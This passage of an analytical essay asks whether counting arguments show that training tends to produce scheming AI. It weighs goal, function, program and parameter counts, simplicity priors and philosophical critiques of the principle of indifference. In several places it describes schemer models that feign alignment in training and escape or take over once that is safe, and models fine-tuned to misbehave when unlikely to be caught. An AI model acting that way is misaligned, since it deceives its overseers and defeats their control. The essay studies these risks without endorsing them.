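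Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a simpler kind of goal, reaching a marked square on a grid. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. The best probe identified up to 76% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones available on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were also the best available on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map rather than a different goal. Someone looking only at behaviour might have counted these mistakes as signs of a different goal.

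But the researchers couldn't redirect the model by editing one place in the network. Its moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once with activity from a grid with a different layout. This counts against a simple slot, at least in this model, although a representation of a square's location is closer to a belief about the grid than to a final goal.

In another test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal square. A model whose only goal was to reach that square would make the same moves here as one that also had the goal of picking up keys. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

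## Counting functions, programs or network parameters

Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every possible input, in which case they compute the same function. Anyone counting possible models therefore has to decide whether to count functions or settings of the weights. A third option is to count programs, the written instructions for computing a function. The choice can reverse the result of a counting argument, even in a case as simple as learning to add.

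### A counting argument for overfitting

A network overfits when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, so it fails on new ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope copy Carlsmith's argument step by step to conclude that networks should always overfit. On this copied argument, a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

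They apply this to an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can take 10,000 values, which makes 100 million problems, and the sums run from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these 19,999 answers to each problem, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. Writing down one of them would take about 179 megabytes. The training set contained 992 problems, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data perfectly.

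Almost all of these functions are useless for addition. One picked at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions get more than half right, but the number was too small for their software. A rough estimate is one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems. By the same counting argument, larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

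Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can compute functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a set of held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks still got almost every training example right, but did no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalise. In one task with two possible answers, SGD found a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, although many nearby settings of the weights also fit the training data and got less than 53% right.

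So even if most functions that fit the training data have some property, it doesn't follow that a trained network will probably have it. Belrose and Pope add that the hazy counting argument has a parody too, since there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. Many machine-learning researchers once found that argument persuasive, which is a reason to distrust the intuition that the similar argument about schemers is persuasive. But the parody provides little direct evidence about schemers, because the new addition problems were much like the training problems, and a schemer that understood its situation would also get such problems right.

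### One line, many programs

Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody fails because it counts the wrong things. He illustrated this with an argument he considers mistaken, about a model trained on points that lie on a straight line. The argument is that there are more ways to memorise the points than to learn the line, because there is only one way to learn the line, whereas a model that memorises the points can give any output elsewhere. Hubinger objected that there are many ways to learn the line, because many different programs draw it, including the shortest one with comments or other code that does nothing added.

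Suppose every program is 20 bits long, and any bits a program doesn't need can be 0 or 1 without affecting what it does. A program that needs *s* of its *n* bits then has 2^(*n* − *s*) variants. If drawing the line takes 8 bits, the other 12 are free, so 2^12 = 4,096 programs draw the line. A memorising program might need 15 bits to store the points and use the other 5 to decide what to do elsewhere, which gives 2^5 = 32 programs, each computing a different function. The line is therefore only one of 33 functions, or 3%, but 4,096 of the 4,128 programs compute it, or about 99%.

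The same reasoning gives the right answer for addition. Storing 992 answers in a table takes about 14,170 bits, so programs that start with this table make up at most 2^−14,170 of all programs, however many things they do on the remaining problems. A program that actually adds is surely much shorter. If it takes 1,000 bits, its share is 2^−1,000, which is 2^13,170 times that upper bound.

The table also weakens another of Belrose and Pope's parodies. Some people argue that SGD will favour schemers because their goals can be very simple. Belrose and Pope reply that an overfitting network could also be very simple outside its training set, for example by giving the same answer to every new problem. But the network would still have to store the training answers, whereas a capable schemer could work them out.

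In this discussion, Hubinger usually imagines infinitely long strings of bits instead of 20-bit programs. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose objected that this gives short programs exponentially more weight than long ones, and that this is a substantive assumption, not indifference. Hubinger answered that the weights follow from the standard derivation in information theory, in which each bit the computer reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a program of *s* bits has probability 2^−*s*. The derivation is sound, but it applies indifference to the bits of one particular programming language. In a language with a very short command for memorising data, memorising would get more weight.

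Turner pointed out that a draft of the essay had said the parody fails because it counts functions instead of parameterizations. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that version, and agreed that a counting argument over functions doesn't work. He would accept a count over the weights of real networks, but doesn't think anyone understands those networks well enough to do it effectively. Turner said this was basically his view too.

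Belrose didn't accept the diagnosis, because the essay targeted indifference reasoning in general, not just indifference over functions. Belrose also thought people most naturally read the counting argument as about functions, or more precisely about equivalence classes of functions that correspond to goals. On this reading, every function that would lead a model to pursue paperclips belongs to one class, and we count the classes.

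It seems fair to read Carlsmith's strict argument as counting settings of a network's weights, and on this reading we can at least see why someone would expect more schemers than saints. But as one participant in the discussion pointed out, the claim that more settings lead to scheming is empirical and could easily be false.

### What counting adds to simplicity

If simpler programs get more weight, it is unclear why the number of goals should matter. Zack Davis raised this problem in a review of Belrose and Pope's essay. Davis expected training to favour simpler goals, and asked what a correct counting argument would look like.

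Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the comment about the word lists that start with "AARDVARK" and "HELPFULNESS" in reply to Davis. He considers the counting argument and the simplicity argument two ways of stating the same argument. In the simplicity version, "The goal is" is a shorter instruction than "The goal is helpfulness", so it leaves more bits free to take any value.

Suppose programs are 20 bits long, "The goal is" takes 10 bits, and naming a goal takes another 8. Then 2^10 = 1,024 programs begin with "The goal is", and only 2^2 = 4 of them specify helpfulness, or one in 256. This fraction stays the same whether we sort the other 1,020 programs into 255 goals or five. If we divide the paperclip goal into steel and brass paperclips, specifying the metal takes one more bit, so each kind gets half the weight that paperclips had.

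Counting here means adding up the weights of the programs, so the answer depends on those weights. The number of bits it takes to specify helpfulness is especially important. If the model already has a concept of what its developers want, and pointing to it takes 2 bits instead of 8, one program in four is helpful. The extra instructions that scheming requires also matter. In the original example, if scheming took eight more bits of planning than honest helpfulness, four programs would scheme and four would be helpful.

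Belrose and Pope warn that if we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use an intuitive sense of simplicity to work out what is likely. Carlsmith also finds that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how SGD is supposed to select for it. He takes Hubinger to measure simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm.

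Davis had also suggested that training would favour the simplest goal that fits all the training problems. Byrnes replied that every goal fits them if the model can scheme, and that the very simplest goal would be badly misaligned anyway. He said the argument would have very little force if other reasons made scheming unrealistic.

Deception also requires long-term planning, which makes a deceptive model more complicated. Byrnes agreed that this counts against a network being able to deceive at all, and pointed out that networks with random weights and GPT-2, an early language model, couldn't. But people who worry about scheming are asking about powerful AI, so they have already assumed that training has produced this ability. That seems right, and an equally capable aligned model would have the ability too, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between aligned models and schemers. However,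 the assumption doesn't account for the extra reasoning a schemer would do with this ability.

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, weights programs only by their length, while a speed prior also penalises long running times. Byrnes accepted that a speed prior counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, though he thought the effect might be tiny. Davis replied that the original comments had assumed real networks behave more like a speed prior, and lowered the essay's rating to +1.

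Neither prior clearly describes real networks. Belrose argued that deep learning doesn't search through programs of different lengths and running times, because developers fix a network's size and structure before training. Scheming would then use up part of a fixed capacity instead of making a program longer. Belrose thinks that infinite bit strings are irrelevant to deep learning, and that the relevant kind of simplicity comes from the functions networks compute when their weights are random.

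Another commenter told Davis that under any reasonable weighting, models that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh those that generalise as intended. Davis asked why the same argument doesn't rule out image recognition or speech synthesis. Assistants that learned to follow instructions from English examples can also follow them in other languages, even though a model that follows instructions only in English would fit the training data. Davis didn't think these examples showed that superintelligent AI would be safe, but they do suggest that "there are many ways to do well in training" is too general an objection.

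### How much parameter space a function occupies

At Hubinger's talk, an audience member asked whether "model space" meant a model's possible behaviours or its possible parameters. Hubinger said that the two don't match one to one, because a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that the match is "pretty close". Some of the mismatch is harmless. In a layer of 40 units, we can reorder the units, along with their connections, in about 8 × 10^47 ways without changing what the network computes. But nearly every setting of the weights has the same number of these copies, so they cancel out when we compare counts, just as the extra parts do when we split every goal into the same number of parts.

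The rest of the mismatch is large, at least in networks small enough to measure. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions that give a yes or no for each of the 2^7 = 128 ways to set seven switches. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions' shares of parameter space ranged over about 38 orders of magnitude. If the shares had been equal, the same function would almost certainly never have appeared twice. The largest shares belonged to simple functions, meaning those whose list of 128 answers compresses well.

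But there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, while in the standard network, the share of random weights that produce each one shrinks roughly as 2^−*K*. The two effects nearly cancel, so random weights are about as likely to produce a function of one complexity as of another. If the bias toward simplicity were slightly weaker, and each share shrank as 2^(−0.9*K*), functions with complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those with complexity 20.

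The researchers weakened the preference by drawing the random weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average share, but there were so many complex functions that they dominated as a group. The researchers then trained networks with the standard and wider distributions on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. When the target function was simple, the standard network generalised much better than the one with the wider distribution, and when the target was very complex, both did poorly. So the number of functions matters, but we can't tell how much without knowing how quickly their shares shrink as complexity increases.

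These shares describe networks with random weights, but SGD doesn't choose weights at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting points, stopped most of them as soon as they got every training example right, and counted how often each function came up. They report that these frequencies roughly match what we would get by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data, though details such as the training settings can still make a difference.

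*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a model's trained weights, because nobody could find a trained language model by drawing weights at random. From there, the method moves in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by more than a set amount. It repeats this from the same starting point in many directions and uses the distances to estimate the size of the region in which the model behaves almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the paper estimates that random initial weights have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region.

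These estimates are very sensitive to error. In 31 million dimensions, underestimating every distance by 1% makes the volume too small by a factor of about 10^134,000. A few unusually long directions can also account for most of the volume, and a random sample will usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

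A count over parameters needs a measure, just as a count over goals does. Some weights have no effect on a model's answers to the test data, such as those connected to a part of the image that is always blank. Under a uniform measure, the region of parameters that give similar answers is infinitely large, because these weights can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by using the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights. Belrose had argued in the earlier discussion that this choice doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, because it describes what developers do. This is an advantage over counting goals from a list, although SGD could still favour some regions more than their size suggests.

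Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one, each with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network occupied the larger region of parameter space until about 30,000 steps into training, but ended up in the smaller one. They could detect the final difference even with training images on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. They call their results broadly consistent with the idea that functions that generalise badly are numerous but take up little parameter space, though they say this idea needs more testing.

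### Are schemers' regions larger?

Nobody seems to have measured how much parameter space schemer and non-schemer goals occupy. Those sizes could easily reverse the result of counting goals. Suppose that, in the earlier list of 95 schemer goals and five others, a non-schemer goal occupies on average 100 times as much space as a schemer goal. The schemers' share then falls from 95% to 95/595, or about 16%. If a schemer goal instead occupies ten times as much space as a non-schemer goal, their share rises to 950/955, or more than 99%. The measurements on small networks suggest that differences of this size are entirely possible, but they don't show which kind of goal occupies more space.

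Scherlis and Belrose's method couldn't settle this by itself, because it measures the region around one network, and models with the same goal could be scattered across many regions. The region also depends on the test data. A saint and a schemer give the same answers in training, so if the data contain only training situations, a region around a saint could include schemers. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring which starting weights lead to a given behaviour after training, which would come much closer to the probability we want. For now, they only hope that estimates like theirs will eventually help detect scheming.

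The closest thing to a test on schemers used POSER, a benchmark that includes language models fine-tuned to misbehave when they are unlikely to be caught. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, found that it was not competitive with the benchmark's own technique, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its weights. The researchers tried measuring the change in behaviour differently and disturbing only one layer, but the two methods still gave widely different results. Even a successful detector wouldn't have shown how often ordinary training produces schemers, because these models had been deliberately trained to misbehave.

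People still make guesses about the whole of parameter space. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader imagined a language model with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its weights. Some settings would produce a superintelligent AI, and the reader expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The essay's author thought this was a more reasonable starting point than a count of goals, but said it revealed little without a particular training process. The reader largely agreed, and used made-up numbers to illustrate how the chance of friendliness might change. It was one in 10^9999 for a superintelligent network with random weights, about 20% for one built from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. The reader wrote that almost all the work goes into figuring out how training details change the odds.

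## Proposals for a privileged way of dividing the possibilities

So far, the probability of a schemer has depended on whether we count goals, behaviours, functions or weights, and on how finely we divide them. This would not be a problem if one way of dividing the possibilities were correct. Philosophers have proposed several ways to identify it, usually using examples such as coins, cards and marbles, and we can apply each to goals.

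### The finest partition

The simplest proposal is to divide the possibilities as finely as we can and weight them equally. This gives the right answer for two tossed coins, but the colours of book covers have no finest division, because we can always split an interval of wavelengths again. Norton points out that using single wavelengths doesn't help. There are infinitely many, so each gets probability zero, and we can't work out how likely the cover is to be red by adding up zeros.

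Goals, like colours, seem to be divisible into ever finer possibilities. A model could want paperclips that weigh at least 1 gram, at least 1.1 grams, or at least any weight in between. A network's weights have finitely many settings, but even these can be divided further, because a computer's chips can store each setting in many different physical states. Smithson (2017), in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, raises a similar issue about playing cards. A four of clubs can be in many microphysical states, and he thinks it would be implausible if we always had to apply indifference at the level of fundamental physics.

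Assigning equal probabilities can lead to a contradiction even when the number of possibilities is finite, as in Norton's diamond checkerboard. The board has 13 squares, in rows of one, three, five, three and one, and its columns have the same lengths. Someone has chosen a square by an unknown method. If we have no reason to expect one row rather than another, each row gets 1/5. The top and bottom rows each consist of one square in the middle column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But if we have no reason to expect one column rather than another, the middle column gets 1/5. No set of probabilities for the 13 squares satisfies both. The board looks the same after a quarter turn, so we can't prefer the rows to the columns.

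Some pairs of groupings don't conflict. If we give nine of the squares a probability of 1/15 each and the other four 1/10 each, then each of the five diagonals in either direction has a total probability of 1/5.

Someone who favours the finest partition could reply that each square should get a probability of 1/13, whatever probabilities the rows then get. That is consistent, but it makes us five times as confident in the middle row as in the top one, when we know nothing about the method of choosing except that it picks a square.

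We get a similar conflict if we sort models by what they want and by how far ahead they look. Suppose a model can want coins, reward, paperclips, staples or stamps, either within the episode or in the long run. Assume that all the long-run goals lead to scheming, and that a model that wants paperclips, staples or stamps only within the episode doesn't earn enough reward to be included. Five of the seven remaining combinations are schemers, or 71%. If we give equal weight to the five things a model can want, schemers get at least 3/5, because the included models that want paperclips, staples or stamps are all schemers. If we give equal weight to the two time horizons, schemers get 1/2, so we can't do both, as with the rows and columns.

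### Explanatorily basic variables

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes that we give equal probabilities to the possibilities at the most basic level of explanation. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green marbles, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we divide the possibilities by the state of the lamp, and 1/3 if we divide them by the colour of the marble. Most people would say 1/3, and Huemer's explanation is that the marble determines the state of the lamp. He treats causes as more basic than their effects, earlier events as more basic than later ones, and parts as more basic than wholes. At least sometimes, he also treats the facts on which something supervenes as more basic than the thing itself.

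The rule also works for some continuous quantities. Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The probability that she takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the possible durations, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over the possible average speeds. Huemer spreads it over the speeds, because how fast Sue drives determines how long she takes.

The example closest to AI goals is an artificial conscious brain that someone has put into one of 4 million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasurable and the rest are neutral. The probability of pain is 1/3 if pain, pleasure and neutrality get equal weight, but 2.5% if the physical states do. Huemer thinks 2.5% is right, because the physical state determines how the brain feels.

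A network's weights seem to determine its goal in much the same way, at least if we hold its surroundings fixed. Under Huemer's rule, we would then count settings of the weights rather than goals. This holds even if goals explain behaviour, as goal realists think, because the weights would in turn explain the goals.

Training produces the final weights from the starting weights, the training data and the order of the batches, so these are more basic than the finished network. At this level we may hardly need the principle of indifference, because developers draw the starting weights from a known distribution and can look up the data. They choose the data for reasons, so treating every possible dataset as equally likely would make little sense.

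In the marble example, Huemer specifies which colours turn the lamp on, but nobody knows which starting weights and data lead to scheming. Suppose there are 1,000 possible training runs, each leading to one of the 100 goals in the earlier table, and we don't know which runs lead to which goals. If we give equal weight to every way of assigning goals to runs, the probability of a schemer is 95%, the same as when we counted goals. If we instead assign Carlsmith's four kinds of model to the runs, again weighting every assignment equally, it is 25%. Under Huemer's rule, we should stop counting goals, but we end up counting them anyway when we don't know how the basic facts lead to goals.

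Huemer admits that we often don't know what the most basic level is. He suggests using the most basic level we know about and revising our initial probabilities if we discover a deeper one, as chemists might have done on learning that atoms have parts. This is reasonable, but it means a probability of scheming based on his rule could change a lot when researchers learn more about how networks work.

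Smithson objects that the rule can't choose between partitions at the same level of explanation. Dividing the possible draws from a deck into "three of clubs" and "anything else" gives the three of clubs a probability of 1/2, instead of the 1/52 it gets when each card is a separate possibility. Both partitions are about types of card, so neither is more basic. On Huemer's behalf, Smithson suggests allowing only symmetric partitions, whose cells are either the most specific possibilities at their level or groups containing equal numbers of them. We could then use the 52 cards or the four suits, but not "three of clubs" and "anything else".

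To divide goals into the most specific possibilities, we would need to know which goals are the most specific. Card players know which cards are in the deck, but we have no such list for goals. Even a goal that looks specific, such as making paperclips, can be divided further into making steel paperclips and making brass ones.

Smithson doesn't think that symmetry is enough, because it can make a category more probable just because it has more members. He considers a dispute about whether the laws of nature are deterministic, probabilistic or, as the philosopher David Hume's followers think, only summaries of what happens. There are vastly more possible probabilistic laws than laws of the other two types, so spreading probability evenly over all the specific laws makes it certain that the laws are probabilistic. "Surely this is no way to settle a dispute," he says. One could make the same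 objection to concluding that training produces schemers just because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

Another of his objections affects whether we can learn anything from safety tests. Huemer wants to show that we can learn from experience. If a process has a fixed but unknown chance of success, and we spread our probability evenly over the possible values of that chance, we get the rule that gave 11/12 after ten heads. A safety researcher using this rule would become more confident in a model each time it passed a test.

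Smithson adds the hypothesis that the chance of success has been fixed until now but will then drop to zero. This predicts the same record so far as the hypothesis that the chance stays fixed forever, so no number of successes can distinguish the two. If the hypothesis that the chance stays fixed starts with probability *s* and Smithson's starts with probability *t*, the probability of another success approaches *s*/(*s* + *t*) as the record gets longer, or 1/2 if *s* and *t* are equal. Huemer divides the possibilities into a chance that stays fixed and one that doesn't, and on his assumptions the probability of another success approaches 1. Again, both partitions are at the same level. Smithson's hypothesis also describes a schemer fairly well if the next test is the first situation in which the schemer could safely escape.

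### Natural properties

A chance that stays fixed until this moment and then drops to zero looks contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem of contrived hypotheses famous in the 1950s with the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "all emeralds are green" seems a sensible conclusion.

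We can't exclude "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" means blue if someone examines the thing before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are nevertheless more natural than others, whatever language people speak. On his view, physics aims to discover the perfectly natural properties, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. We could then require a partition to divide the possibilities according to more natural properties.

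Requiring goals to be natural would count against wanting paperclips until 2040 and staples afterwards. That seems useful, because otherwise we could make a new goal for every date and every pair of objects. But the results depend on whether we apply the requirement to goals or to behaviour. Requiring natural behaviour will favour saints, because a schemer's behaviour is rather like grue, in that it collects coins until it can safely escape and then does something else. A schemer may do just as well as a saint if we require natural goals instead, since its goal may be an ordinary one, such as wanting paperclips at all times.

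Naturalness in Lewis's sense also seems hard to measure for such goals. Definitions of "paperclip" and "helpful" in terms of fundamental physics would both be enormously long. Even if we could compare their lengths, naturalness comes in degrees, so it might justify giving some goals more weight than others, as a preference for simplicity does, without determining what counts as a single goal.

### Natural latents

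Wentworth, who criticised Belrose and Pope's view of goals, has worked on a mathematical account of which concepts are natural. A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but use to explain what we do observe. Suppose we have two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A natural latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

1. Once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
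2. We can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and two people each toss it 1,000 times. The coin's bias explains why their records are similar, and either person can be practically certain of the bias from their own tosses. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

If two latents both meet the conditions exactly, each determines the other. To prove this, let Λ′ be a second natural latent. We can work out Λ′ from *X*₁ or from *X*₂, and the two answers always agree. But once we know Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So once we know Λ, we also know Λ′, and the same argument with Λ and Λ′ swapped shows that Λ′ determines Λ. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have also proved versions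 of this for latents that meet the conditions approximately.

This would let two minds with the same observations translate each other's natural concepts, however differently the minds are built. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. For example, suppose two coins show the same face three times in four, and all four combinations of faces can occur. The only thing we can work out with certainty from either coin alone never changes, so it can't explain why the coins tend to agree.

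The broader idea that the world is full of natural latents, and that humans and AI systems will mostly learn the same ones, is a conjecture. The idea that AI goals will be about these latents is also a conjecture. Wentworth has this second idea in mind when he expects a model's internal goals to roughly match the world.

If the conjectures are true, we would have a reason to treat two models as having the same goal when they represent paperclips differently but mean the same thing. But we still wouldn't know how many goals there are. "Steel", "brass" and "paperclip" could all be natural concepts, so wanting steel paperclips and wanting brass ones could be two natural goals. The theorem also takes *X*₁ and *X*₂ as given, and different observations can have different natural latents. Nor does it establish how likely a model is to want the things it has natural concepts for.

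### What matters to the decision

A more practical proposal is to make only the distinctions that a decision requires. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, mentions a suggestion of this kind by the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman, who would use scientific judgement to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the problem. For AI, the most important question might be whether humans keep control. It matters much less whether a model that took over would make paperclips or staples.

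If we divide the possibilities into only two cells, humans keeping control and humans losing it, each gets a probability of 1/2. The same method gives 1/2 for any yes-or-no question, including whether humans will lose control to a pocket calculator.

These probabilities also conflict with each other. Suppose ten AI systems might each try to take over. If we consider each system separately, each has a 1/2 chance of trying, and if they are independent, the chance that none tries is 1/1,024. But if we ask only whether any of them will try, the chance that none does is 1/2. Similarly, if someone's decision depends on whether humans would lose control peacefully or violently, the possibilities are keeping control, losing it peacefully, and losing it violently, so the chance of keeping control falls from 1/2 to 1/3. People who want to know different things would therefore disagree about the chance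 of a takeover even if they had the same evidence.

The proposal is right that if the goals of making paperclips and making staples would be equally bad for us, we can add their probabilities and ignore the difference between the goals. But we need those probabilities first, and we can't get them from knowing what we care about.

### Keeping indifference without choosing a partition

Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference without saying which partition is correct. Roger White thinks the paradoxes depend on the false assumption that our evidence is symmetric in several ways at once. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack (2010) explains White's argument using a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side under 1 inch than one over 1 inch, and no more reason to expect an area under 1 square inch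 than one between 1 and 2 square inches.

A square plate has a side under 1 inch exactly when its area is under 1 square inch. So if both claims are true, we have no more reason to expect a side over 1 inch than an area between 1 and 2 square inches. That can't be right, because a side over 1 inch allows any area from 1 to 4 square inches. White concludes that at least one of the two claims is false. The principle of indifference doesn't apply to the possibilities in a false claim, so there is no paradox.

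We can make the same argument about goals. If our evidence supports aligned and misaligned goals equally, and also supports aligned goals and wanting paperclips equally, it must support misaligned goals and wanting paperclips equally, even though wanting paperclips is only one way to be misaligned. On White's view, anyone who accepts both symmetries has made a mistake, though we can't tell from the argument which one to give up. Someone who counts goals therefore has to show that the evidence is symmetric between the goals on their list, and being unable to think of a difference doesn't show that.

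Novack also defends indifference but thinks White gives up too much. If we know nothing that bears on either of two possibilities, it is hard to see how we could have more reason to believe one of them. Novack instead rejects the assumption that if our evidence is symmetric between A and B, and between B and C, it must be symmetric between A and C. Suppose a witness to a robbery looks at a long series of colour samples that changes gradually from one colour to another. The witness can't tell any neighbouring pair apart, so has no more reason to think the getaway car matched one than the other. But the witness may have very good reason to think it matched the first sample rather than the last. This seems right about colours, but it is less clear that it helps with goals, because the difference between aligned and misaligned goals isn't made up of steps too small for us to notice.

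Another objection to White is that having no more reason to believe one thing than another isn't the same as having equally good reasons to believe both. Suppose an urn contains marbles of unknown colours. We may have no more reason to expect a black marble than a white one, or than one in a particular shade of white. Yet we have more reason to expect a white marble than one in that particular shade. One explanation is that our evidence for black can't be compared with our evidence for either of the others. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defence fails. If the evidence for aligned and misaligned goals can't be compared, being unable to choose between them is no reason to give them equal probabilities.

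In *How to be indifferent*, Liu (2024) treats the clash between partitions as part of a wider debate about evidence. Permissivists think the same evidence can sometimes support more than one set of probabilities, while impermissivists think it always supports exactly one. Liu argues both can keep the principle of indifference by adapting arguments they already use elsewhere.

A permissivist could say that 25% and 95% are both reasonable probabilities for a schemer, because each comes from a reasonable partition. This would make the counting argument much weaker, since we could no longer use it to show that a low probability is unreasonable. An impermissivist could say that only one of the figures is right, even if we can't tell which. A correct count would then still be possible, but we would need some other way to find it.

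### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton thinks that all these attempts to save equal probabilities start from the mistaken assumption that beliefs must always be probabilities. He accepts that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason, and regards this as close to a platitude. He thinks the paradoxes arise because people combine this principle with the assumption about probabilities.

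Norton doubts that any feature makes one description of the possibilities the right one to use. Even if we found one, he suggests, the paradoxes would return for someone who didn't know about it. Some pairs of descriptions are also perfectly symmetric, so neither could have such a feature. Norton's example is a mixture of wine and water, but the ratio of schemer to non-schemer goals illustrates the same point. Suppose all we know is that there are between half and twice as many schemer goals as non-schemer goals. If we spread our probability evenly over the ratio of schemer to non-schemer goals, there is a 2/3 chance that schemer goals are in the majority, but if we spread it evenly over the inverse ratio, the chance is 1/3.

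Some distributions treat the two descriptions alike. One makes the probability density at each ratio *r* proportional to 1/*r*, which gives a 1/2 chance that schemer goals are in the majority. But infinitely many other distributions also treat the two descriptions alike, and Norton argues that even simple problems can have several symmetries whose requirements conflict.

Norton replaces the probability distribution with a single degree of support, *I*, for every possibility that isn't certain or impossible. Splitting possibilities, merging them or replacing one with its opposite doesn't change this degree. If we knew nothing about a model's goal, we would give *I* to the possibilities that it is aligned, that it is misaligned and that it wants paperclips. These degrees don't add up like probabilities, so listing more misaligned goals doesn't change the support for misalignment.

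In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva (2019) thinks Norton's rule avoids the contradictions but leads to terrible bets. In his example, one gamble pays $1,000,000 if the area of a square is between 1 and 2 square feet, and another pays the same if it is between 1 and 4. Someone equally confident in both wouldn't pay anything to swap the first gamble for the second, even though the second wins whenever the first does and in many other cases too. Similarly, someone following Norton's rule wouldn't pay anything to replace insurance against a model that wants paperclips with insurance against every misaligned model.

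Eva's own rule is that when we have no evidence about which cell of a partition is the true one, we should be neither more confident in one cell than in another nor equally confident in them. We could still be more confident in the second gamble than in the first, because the range from 1 to 2 is part of the range from 1 to 4.

He proves that if we have no evidence, this rule leaves us only the comparisons that logic requires. The proof also assumes that if we are at least as confident in *q* as in *p*, we are at least as confident in "not *p*" as in "not *q*". Suppose we are at least as confident in *q* as in *p*, although *p* could be true without *q*. Then we are at least as confident in "not *p*" as in "not *q*". We must also be at least as confident in "not *q*" as in "*p* but not *q*", since "*p* but not *q*" implies "not *q*". So we are at least as confident in "not *p*" as in "*p*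 but not *q*". But these are two cells of a partition whose third cell is "*p* and *q*", so the rule forbids us to compare them.

When we count goals, this means we should be more confident that a model is misaligned than that it wants paperclips, and more confident that it wants paperclips than that it wants steel ones. We shouldn't compare how likely schemers and saints are, whether the list has 95 kinds of schemer or one. Splitting the paperclip goal adds comparisons between that goal and its varieties, but never makes scheming more likely than not.

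Eva also wants to show that people who start out this ignorant can learn. On a rival approach, an ignorant person has a range of probabilities, but Eva cites Susanna Rinard's finding that someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 typically keeps that range whatever they see. In Rinard's example, an urn contains either only green marbles or marbles of several colours, one tenth of them green. We draw a green marble, which should favour the first possibility. On Eva's account, we compare "all green, and we draw green" with "one tenth green, and we draw green". He thinks the first is clearly more plausible, so after the draw we should be more confident that the marbles are all green.

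This seems to assume something that an ignorant person doesn't know. A green marble is ten times as likely to come from the all-green urn as from the mixed one, but the mixed urn would still be more likely if it had been a hundred times as likely to begin with. To make Eva's comparison, we have to rule out such lopsided starting points. The same is true of a safety test that saints always pass and schemers pass one time in ten. If a model passes, Eva's method would favour the saint, but only if we already think that schemers aren't more than ten times as likely as saints. If saints and schemers are equally likely to pass, the result gives us no reason to compare them.

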